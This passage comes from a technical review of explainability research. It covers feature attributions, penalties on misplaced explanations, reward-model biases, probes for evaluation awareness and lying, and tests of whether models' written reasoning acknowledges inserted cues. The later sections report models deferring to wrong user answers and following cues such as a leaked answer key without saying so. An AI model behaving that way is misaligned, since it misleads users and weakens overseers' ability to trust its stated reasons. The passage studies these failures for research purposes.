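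A better reply is that the theorem evaluates these methods on a question they don't address. In the example, a score of 1 correctly accounts for the difference between the outputs at x = 0 and x = 1. It misleads only someone who reads it as a forecast of what happens near x = 1. By this argument, SHAP and integrated gradients can have high descriptive accuracy and still be the wrong choice for telling a loan applicant what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues largely accept the practical point, since they advise users to define their task first.

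*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that the theorem depends on complicated models and offers no way forward. Neither criticism is quite fair, since Model B has only two straight pieces and Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model many times on altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a group of ten pixels affects the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided the output can't change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. *Sum-of-Parts* has its own impossibility result, for simple functions of one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead of single features. That would help with the redundant x₁ and x₂ above, where only the pair has a clear effect.

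*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different problem, the ranking of correlated features. In its simulations, two correlated features with equal effects on the target swapped places in the ranking between models about half the time, however strong the correlation. Each ranking may still describe its own model correctly, but the swaps are a reason not to treat one model's ranking as a fact about the data.

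### Finding the cause of an odd explanation

An odd explanation may misreport the model, reveal something the model really does, or merely conflict with a mistaken idea of what is relevant. The tests above can separate these, if an analyst takes them in a sensible order:

1. Work out what the score measures. A gradient shows the effect of a tiny change, and a complete attribution accounts for a difference from a baseline. Sometimes the explanation stops looking odd at this point.
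2. Change the feature in real inputs and watch the output. The replacement should be realistic, such as grass in place of snow. Change the feature alone, then together with others that carry the same information, and compare the effect with equally large changes elsewhere.
3. Shuffle the feature between cases in new data and see whether the loss rises. As in the previous step, include any features that could stand in for it.
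4. Ask whether the feature's connection with the label will hold where people intend to use the model. Data from another source can help, as can an expert who knows how the original data came about.

| Output changes with the feature | Loss rises after shuffling | Connection will hold in use | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Either | The explanation misreports the model |
| Yes | No | Either | The model has fitted noise |
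| Yes | Yes | No | The model relies on a shortcut |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The observer misjudged what is relevant |

An explanation can exaggerate a feature's small but real effect, so the size of each change matters as well as its presence. A suppressor variable usually falls in the bottom row. Checking its association with the target, first alone and then alongside the other features, will show why it looked irrelevant.

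Tests on the model cannot fill in the third column, because the answer depends on what the model is used for. In the pneumonia records, changing a patient's asthma entry would change the predicted risk, and shuffling the asthma entries among patients would raise the loss. Given these same results, an insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care would put asthma in the bottom row, while a doctor deciding whom to send home would put it one row higher.

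## Whether correcting the explanations corrects the model

After finding that a model relies on a shortcut, an analyst can try to repair it. The pneumonia researchers could repair logistic regression by changing the sign of one weight, but a deep network has no single weight for a scanner mark or a snowy background. A popular approach is to have people mark the relevant parts of each input, then train the network with a penalty on attributions that fall elsewhere. The penalty acts directly on the attributions, but it may not change which features the network relies on.

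### A penalty on misplaced attributions

The training loss becomes

prediction loss + λ × explanation loss,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Fourier-based penalty for DNA models has the same form, but needs no marked regions.

Most later work builds on Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their explanation loss is

Σ (A · ∂(Σ log p)/∂x)²,

where the outer sum covers every feature x of every training case. A is 1 if someone has marked the feature as irrelevant in that case and 0 otherwise, and the inner sum adds the log probabilities of all the classes. The loss shrinks gradients in irrelevant places and doesn't try to enlarge them in relevant ones. A model that is confident about a case may properly have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the right ones should be.

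Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network correctly classified 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% for the same design on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to the level for digits without squares.

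Validation loss is a poor guide to choosing λ because the validation images contain the shortcut too. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the two losses are about equal in size. They hope the resulting model will be right for the right reasons, but only if the explanations describe the model faithfully.

In *GradMask*, Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to medical scans that came with an outline of the tumour or organ. Outside the outline, they penalised the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, because a change that moves both scores equally doesn't affect the diagnosis. They trained on only 64 or 128 images and averaged the results over 20 seeds. Test AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreas scans and from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. These datasets had no planted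 shortcut, so the gains may only mean that the penalty reduced ordinary overfitting.

### Better-placed attributions on shifted X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, who included the whole GradMask group, report a weak link between well-placed attributions and good performance on new data. They had expected the two to occur together.

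One task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the diseased patients came from one collection and 90% of the healthy patients from the other, and the validation and test sets reversed this. The marked region was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the researchers had seen differences between the collections. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the marked regions were boxes around the affected areas. The shortcut in that task was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

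Besides the two gradient penalties, the researchers tried training on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the marked region. They also proposed ActDiff, which uses no attributions and instead penalises any difference between the network's internal responses to an image and to its shuffled version.

The table gives averages over ten seeds. To measure overlap, the researchers selected the pixels with the largest gradients, taking as many as the marked region contains. They then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the marked region by the number in at least one of them.

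| Training | AUC, enlarged heart | Overlap, enlarged heart | AUC, pneumonia | Overlap, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

For enlarged hearts, GradMask and ActDiff improved both AUC and overlap, but training on shuffled images gave the best AUC with slightly worse overlap than ordinary training. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap fell a little. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing.

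When the researchers removed the link between disease and shortcut, ordinary training reached AUCs of 0.93 for hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. GradMask still improved overlap on hearts from 0.48 to 0.55, although AUC had almost no room to improve. ActDiff lowered the AUCs to 0.63 for hearts and 0.60 for pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that the marked regions may contain the shortcut. Zech and colleagues found that most parts of a chest X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so a network could keep its attributions inside the marked regions and still recognise which collection an image came from. The AUCs are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned every method on validation images with the same reversed relationship as the test images, which a hospital with only biased data would not have.

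The link was much stronger in a simpler task, in which the network had to tell one cross from two and the shortcut was a box in a bottom corner. The box had a fixed position well away from most of the evidence, which shortcuts in X-rays rarely have.

### Gains from randomly chosen regions

Even if guided training improves performance on shifted data, the marked regions may not be the reason. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often ignore the picture and give the most common answer to that kind of question. In the study's dataset, the most common answers differ between the training and test sets.

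An ordinary model scored 40.1% on the test set. Two methods that pushed its attributions towards regions chosen by people scored 48.2% and 49.1%. The same methods scored 48.0% and 49.2% with regions people had considered unimportant, and did just as well with random regions. A penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, without using any regions, reached 48.9%.

All these methods lowered accuracy on the training set, from 84.0% to between about 70% and 78%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked by making the model forget the usual answers. On a dataset where the usual answers stayed the same, the two methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

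Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, then found a combination that passed this check. It adds four objectives to the ordinary loss:

- **Sufficiency:** give the right answer when only the marked region is visible.
- **Uncertainty:** give all answers equal probability when the marked region is hidden.
- **Invariance:** keep attributions outside the marked region small.
- **Alignment:** make the attributions resemble the marked region.

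On computer-generated scenes, the combination raised accuracy on shifted data from 36.8% to 43.8% with the marked regions but lowered it to 33.3% with random ones, so the choice of regions mattered. But the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human ones fell from 0.29 to 0.23, so the improvement didn't come from making the attributions more similar to human ones overall. Sufficiency alone, which changes the inputs and not the attributions, raised accuracy by 4.1 points. Alignment alone raised accuracy by 4.8 points and also raised the correlation to 0.37.

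Ying and colleagues also compared individual predictions. When an explanation scored well on deletion tests, the prediction was much more likely to be correct if the explanation agreed with the human one. When the explanation scored badly, agreement was almost unrelated to correctness.

### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the four objectives separately on images in which they controlled both the relevant and the irrelevant parts. They pasted small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags onto colour photographs, varying their size, angle and position. The model had to classify each item as one of ten kinds, and the marked region was the item's exact outline.

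They planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the top-left corner, the type of photograph in the background, and a tint over the whole image. Each shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and a further version of the dataset had no shortcut. For each version, they trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and adapted a vision transformer pretrained on other photographs.

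One test set had the same planted shortcut as the training images, and in another the shortcut was random, so it matched the item only 10% of the time. As the shortcut became more reliable, ordinary networks did better on the first test set and worse on the second.

The sufficiency objective, which trains the model on foreground-only views, raised average accuracy on test images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points. It worked best against the coloured square and the most reliable backgrounds, because covering everything except the item removes these shortcuts. It helped less against the tint, which also colours the item. The two objectives that penalise attributions, invariance and alignment, raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. All these gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on the same test images.

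To measure reliance more directly, Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks the item alone on a plain background, then the shortcut alone, and calculated

foreground preference = accuracy on foreground-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images.

A network that relied only on the coloured square would score about 10% on foreground-only images and 100% on shortcut-only images, a preference of −90 points. Sufficiency moved ResNet18 towards the item most reliably, again mainly for the squares and backgrounds. The preference has to be reported with both accuracies, because 30 points could come from 90% and 60% or from 40% and 10%. The uncertainty objective sometimes lowered accuracy on shortcut-only images, but it lowered accuracy on foreground-only images too.

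The comparison also favours the sufficiency objective, because it trains on the same kind of plain-background images that the measure uses. A network could improve its score partly by getting used to such images. The gains on ordinary images with random shortcuts are better evidence that the network changed which features it relies on.

The attribution penalties had a much larger effect on the explanations, raising the share of attribution inside the item's outline by up to 14 points on average. The increase was clearest for the gradient, which the penalties acted on, and for the closely related SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which alter parts of the image and record the network's response. If the network's reliance on the item had changed as much as its gradients, we would expect these methods to show a similar increase.

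Neither kind of training reliably improved fidelity, which the researchers measured by deleting pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, and then in reverse order. When backgrounds matched the item 95% of the time, sufficiency training improved ResNet18's accuracy and its preference for the foreground, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods.

Fidelity can fall even if the training worked. An explanation only has to find the coloured square when that square decides the answer, but a network that uses the shape of a shoe relies a little on many pixels, which are harder to rank. However, fidelity fell again when all four objectives together improved accuracy, foreground preference and attribution on the images with squares. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had moved further towards the item than the network's behaviour had.

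### Meeting the penalty while keeping the shortcut

Very different models can have the same attributions on the training data. Suppose a shortcut s is always −1 or 1 in training and always equals the target. The models

f(s) = s and g(s) = (3s − s³)/2

are both right on every training case. The gradient of f is 1 everywhere, while the gradient of g is (3 − 3s²)/2, which is 0 at both −1 and 1. A gradient penalty therefore favours g and gives it a perfect score. But changing s from −1 to 1 still moves g's output from −1 to 1, exactly as it does for f.

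*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for Gaussian processes, a flexible method of fitting curves. Forcing the gradient with respect to the shortcut to zero at every training point makes the curve ignore the shortcut elsewhere only if the curve is also very smooth, but too much smoothness can stop it from fitting the real task.

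Some penalties, including the invariance objective in the clothing experiment, use the share of attribution that falls outside the marked region. A network can reduce this share without using the shortcut any less. Suppose the score is 3s + x₁, where x₁ is a relevant pixel, so the shortcut has 75% of the total absolute gradient. Now take two other pixels in the marked region, x₂ and x₃, that always have the same value, and change the score to

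3s + x₁ + 4x₂ − 4x₃.

No prediction changes, but the shortcut's share falls to 3/12, or 25%.

If the penalty uses the absolute size of the gradient instead, the network can shrink all its gradients together. Heo and colleagues trained networks on images that were half digit and half decoy, where the decoy indicated the label. With a gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023, but that was about 26% of the gradient on the digit. A network trained to resist changes to the decoy had a much larger gradient on the decoy, 6.7, but that was only 5% of its gradient on the digit.

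Penalties on Grad-CAM heatmaps leave another loophole. These heatmaps show positions in a late layer, where each position may contain information from distant parts of the image. The attribution can therefore lie inside a box even though the evidence came from outside it.

In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used such a penalty to train four networks on chest X-rays with boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. The share of attribution inside the right boxes rose from 0.14 to 0.63 in one network and from 0.05–0.10 to 0.40–0.57 in the other three. Mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images by each abnormality, rose by 0.03 to 0.07 in three of the networks and hardly changed in the fourth. They trained each version only once, and they say that better-placed heatmaps are not direct evidence of what causes the predictions.

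An experiment on metal fatigue shows that training can move a network's heatmap towards an arbitrary area. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a crack from measurements of how a metal surface had shifted. They guided some networks' heatmaps towards the area of high stress around the tip, and others' towards a small square in the bottom-right corner. The heatmaps guided towards the corner also moved towards their target, though they matched it less closely, and those networks could still find the crack.

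A model's reliance on a shortcut can also change with little change in its explanations. *HullProbe* (2026) tested five methods of reducing this reliance, using pictures of ships with hulls tinted according to the label. The methods differed by up to 0.27 on a measure of how much changing the tint altered the predictions, but by at most 0.05 in the share of attribution on the hull. An analyst who checked only the heatmaps would hardly have noticed the difference in reliance on the tint.

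### Lower scores on the original test set

If the training does remove a shortcut, accuracy on the original test set may fall, because the shortcut still works there, as the scanner mark did in the earlier X-ray example. Dembinsky and colleagues found this trade-off in several settings, where accuracy rose with random shortcuts but fell with the original ones.

Removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy even if the shortcut adds no information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives an example with two genuine features, z₁ and z₂, a target y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a shortcut s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

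Without the shortcut, the smallest weights that fit this case are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. With it, they are 1 for z₁, 0 for z₂ and 1 for s. Because s contains αz₂, the second model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α. If α = 2, the second model predicts every new case perfectly, so removing the shortcut hurts. If α = −2, it is further from the truth than the first model, so removing the shortcut helps. We can't tell from the training data whether removal will help, because z₂ never varied.

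Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. Khani and Liang trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour as a cue made the predictions more sensitive to whether the person was wearing earrings.

A lower score on the original test set therefore doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the shortcut. If accuracy also falls when the shortcut is random, the training has probably just made the network worse.

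### When guided training helps

Guided training can help only if the network relies on something that the marked regions exclude. None of the objectives notably improved results on the clothing images without a shortcut, and the gains were small when the shortcut was weak.

Changing the irrelevant part of the input during training, as well as penalising its gradient, helps. Heo and colleagues looked for the change to the irrelevant pixels that most increased the loss, then trained the network to give the right answer despite that change. They compared this method with a gradient penalty on the digits with decoys, on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves in which the background was the shortcut, and on photographs of skin lesions. For leaves and lesions, the table gives accuracy on the group of images where the network did worst.

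| Training | Digits, average | Leaves, worst group | Skin lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Changes to irrelevant pixels | 67.6% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

On the digits, the two methods made up for each other's weaknesses. The penalty reduced the gradient on the decoy but also weakened the network's response to the digit. Changing the images preserved that response, but the changes could not cover every way of altering half an image.

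The quality of the marked regions also matters. Talies and colleagues calculated theirs with an established formula for the stress around a crack, and report that the guided networks generalised better to new data. Results with human annotations are more mixed. In *Divisive Decisions* (2025), a study of saliency-guided training, one way of using these annotations raised the AUC for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651 but did not improve performance on the other generalisation tasks.

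Even a successful correction can make a model less accurate on some cases. About half of the harmless lesions in the skin photographs had a coloured patch beside them. An ordinary network correctly classified 79.6% of the cancers but only 55.9% of the harmless lesions without a patch, presumably because it had learned to associate a missing patch with cancer. With both of Heo and colleagues' methods, accuracy on those harmless lesions rose to 69.6%, but accuracy on the cancers fell to 70.4%. The corrected network depends less on the patch, but a clinic would have to decide how many more missed cancers it could accept, or lower the threshold for calling a lesion suspicious.

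## Reward models, probes and stated reasons in language models

Besides scoring input features, researchers explain a language model by training small classifiers on its internal activity, reading the reasons it writes for its answers, or having another model describe its internal features. Each of these methods can score well on some measure of accuracy without describing the model correctly. Reward models, which developers use to train language models, have the more familiar problem of predicting well while relying on the wrong features.

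### Predicting which answer people prefer

A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a number, the reward, that is meant to show how good the answer is. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has chosen the better one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

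P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. With rewards of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. Developers then train a language model to write answers that get high rewards, so anything the reward model wrongly favours is likely to become more common in the language model's answers.

Held-out preference accuracy is the share of new pairs in which a reward model gives the higher reward to the answer people chose, regardless of which features determined the rewards. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training dataset. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time. A model that rewarded only list formatting would be right on about 65.5% of such pairs, in held-out data as well as in training.

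### Changing the style of an answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured reliance on style by having a language model rewrite answers to add one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, or vagueness. The language model then rewrote each result to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, reduces the influence of rewriting's side effects. They used 100 questions for each feature and had three people judge each pair.

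Four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, their preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people in over half the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They disagreed in only about 15% of pairs for lists, because people liked the lists too. List formatting may therefore be part of what the annotators wanted, even if it seems irrelevant to quality.

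Length is also hard to judge, because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) concludes that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) therefore kept correctness fixed when they varied length. For each school maths problem, they generated a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the two correct versions above the wrong answer equally often.

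None of the five reward models did. An older one, built on the DeBERTa network, could not tell correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues also tested agreement with the user. They kept only the questions where a reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

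| Reward model | Prefers the user's answer when it is wrong | Prefers the user's answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model shows the clearest deference, since it nearly always accepts a correct suggestion and often accepts a wrong one. The DeBERTa model's 63% is harder to interpret because any extra text may disrupt its rankings. It had ranked all of its questions correctly without a suggestion, but only 60% with a correct one.

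Results from a single pair of answers can also depend on the answers' wording. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing the average rewards of 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each question that contains a misconception.

Ranking accuracy barely reflects these problems. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in the internal activity of each of the five models that distinguished padded answers from concise ones. In the DeBERTa model, this cut the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, only fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach failed for user agreement, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

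These tests observe the reward directly, without an explanation method. So where the models' preferences differ from people's, the fault is in the features the reward models rely on.

### Probes that detect the layout of a question

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true, from these numbers without changing the language model. If the probe is accurate on held-out examples, the activations contain information that predicts the label. People often also conclude that the language model represents the concept the label stands for, or even acts on it. This treats the probe as an explanation of the language model, although the probe's accuracy only measures how well it predicts labels.

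In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined probes that are supposed to show whether a language model can tell it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary users' requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, such as four lettered options. Devbunova had a language model rewrite users' requests in that layout, and added conversational questions from a test of dialogue skills. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each group as a test.

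| Text given to the model | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' requests | 0% | 0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test questions | 0% | 100% |

The usual probe had evidently learned the layout. Devbunova had already matched the benchmark questions and users' requests for length. When requests were rewritten in an academic tone without the layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, which rules out formality as the cue.

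The other probe may rely on another shortcut, despite its promising results. The conversational test questions all came from one dataset, and one language model had rewritten all the requests in benchmark layout. A probe could recognise these sources without detecting whether the text was a test. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends training a second probe to identify which dataset each example came from. If the second probe is as accurate as the original, the original may just be recognising datasets. Another check is to remove the part of the activations that is predictable from format and probe what remains, though this can also remove the real signal.

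### Lie detectors that track obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar problems in probes for truth and deception. They gave three language models instructions to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected false answers in character and true answers from the ordinary assistant. Most existing probes separated the two well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true answer followed the ordinary instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

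The researchers removed this clue by placing both answers after the same character instruction. In a separate test, they made telling the truth conflict with following instructions. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. The table gives AUCs for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| How researchers trained the probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth conflicts with obedience |
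|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Activations after the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same messages | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.032 means the probe rated the wrong answer as more truthful in about 97% of pairs. But the probe did well when both answers came after the same character instruction, even though true answers break character. Obedience therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the probe may treat a formatting request differently from a role.

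The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data included orders to give wrong answers, so that answering truthfully meant disobeying. That training makes its perfect score in the last column unsurprising, so the 0.976 is better evidence that the change helped. Some confounders remain unidentified. On Gemma 4, another language model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

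*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also recommends varying the word or symbol the model must output so that it doesn't always go with the same answer.

### Controls for probes

A common control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again, which shows how much the probe can achieve by fitting noise. Another is to train it on the activations of an untrained network. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used both for 195 concepts. Accuracy was 0.50 with shuffled labels, which is chance. On an untrained network, the median was 0.65 or 0.80, depending on which activations the probe read, compared with at least 0.998 on the trained network. Some of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from information in the text that even an untrained network preserves.

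Neither control would have exposed Devbunova's layout problem, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with the layout, and a trained network may represent layout more clearly than an untrained one. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore adds a comparison with the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the two groups of texts.

Probes sometimes outperform classifiers that read only the text, and sometimes do worse. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which capabilities a request calls for. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe was completely right 60.5% of the time, while three text-only classifiers scored 36% to 39%. The activations evidently held information that those classifiers missed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for a probe that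 predicts whether a model is about to answer correctly. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe picked the right one 71% of the time from the first 48 tokens, while a classifier based on word frequencies did so 76% of the time from the same tokens.

Even a probe that detects the intended concept may use information that the language model ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model had been told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. They ranked these features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

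Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Deleting 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting 16 random ones changed 1%. On held-out statements, with 28 features in each group, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The larger effect of the shared features is unsurprising, since Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the output. The more useful result is that a feature's weight in the probe was a poor guide to its effect on the model.

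In all these cases, the explanation is at fault. Devbunova's probe relied on layout, but that doesn't show that the language model relies on layout when it answers.

### Inserting a cue and reading the reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read this text as an explanation of the answer. The inserted-cue test checks whether the text mentions something known to have influenced the answer:

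1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the answer changes to the cued option, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of changed answers that include an acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue, and found 10,276 changed answers. He measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, he asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the second, he searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

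| Model | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
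| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The overall rate was 82.6% by phrases and panel, and 69.7% by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment. The ranking also depends on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first by phrases and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then dismisses the professor's view.

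The wording of the cues probably matters as well. Young cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, while he found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. His cues were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. The rate also varied widely with the kind of cue. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, models acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and a claim about their own earlier answer in 35.5%.

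People who see only the final answer may learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers may omit it simply because they are short.

### False reasons and incomplete reasons

A stated reason is incomplete if it leaves out something that affected the answer, and false if it credits something that had no effect. Suppose a model switches to option C after reading a professor's opinion, but writes only that C fits the chemistry. This reason is incomplete because it omits the opinion. It is also false if the model would have chosen C whatever the chemistry.

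The inserted-cue test measures only whether the model's stated reasons omit the cue. To find out whether the chemistry mattered, a researcher would have to change the chemical facts in the question and see whether the answer changed.

A model can also get a high acknowledgement rate by crediting cues that it didn't use. Suppose a cue changes 200 of 1,000 answers, and the model credits it in 150 of those cases, for a rate of 75%. If the model also credits the cue for 400 of the 800 unaffected answers, it gives 400 false reasons, but its rate is still 75%. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) raises this problem for attempts to increase acknowledgement by altering a model's activations. The alteration might make the model mention an irrelevant cue, or attend to a cue it would otherwise have ignored.

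Some reasoning that doesn't mention the cue may still be accurate, because the cue may not have changed the answer. A model can change its answer for other reasons when asked a question again, and with four options the new answer will sometimes match the cued one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the risk of counting these cases as failures by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is unlikely. It also keeps only questions that the model first answered correctly, so that the model's own mistakes are less likely to be attributed to the cue.

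The test can reveal faults in both the model and the explanation. A model that copies a leaked answer key is faulty even if its stated reasons mention the key, and if they omit it, the explanation is inaccurate too. Whether a model should rely on a professor's opinion is more debatable, because the opinion is reasonable evidence for someone who is unsure, but an explanation that omits its influence is still incomplete.

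Acknowledgement rates alone also don't show how often a model follows a cue without acknowledging it. Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5 have similar rates, 68.3% and 73.1% as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. But cues changed Qwen's answer in 44.6% of runs and MiniMax's in 20.2%, so Qwen followed a cue without acknowledging it in roughly 14% of runs and MiniMax in roughly 5%.

### Describing internal features in words

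A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine. Researchers therefore show a language model some texts that strongly activate a feature and ask it for a short description, such as "legal terms". A second language model then uses only the description to predict which held-out texts activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of these predictions that are correct. In other versions, the second model predicts how strongly each word activates the feature, or judges whether the words marked in a text are the ones that activate it.

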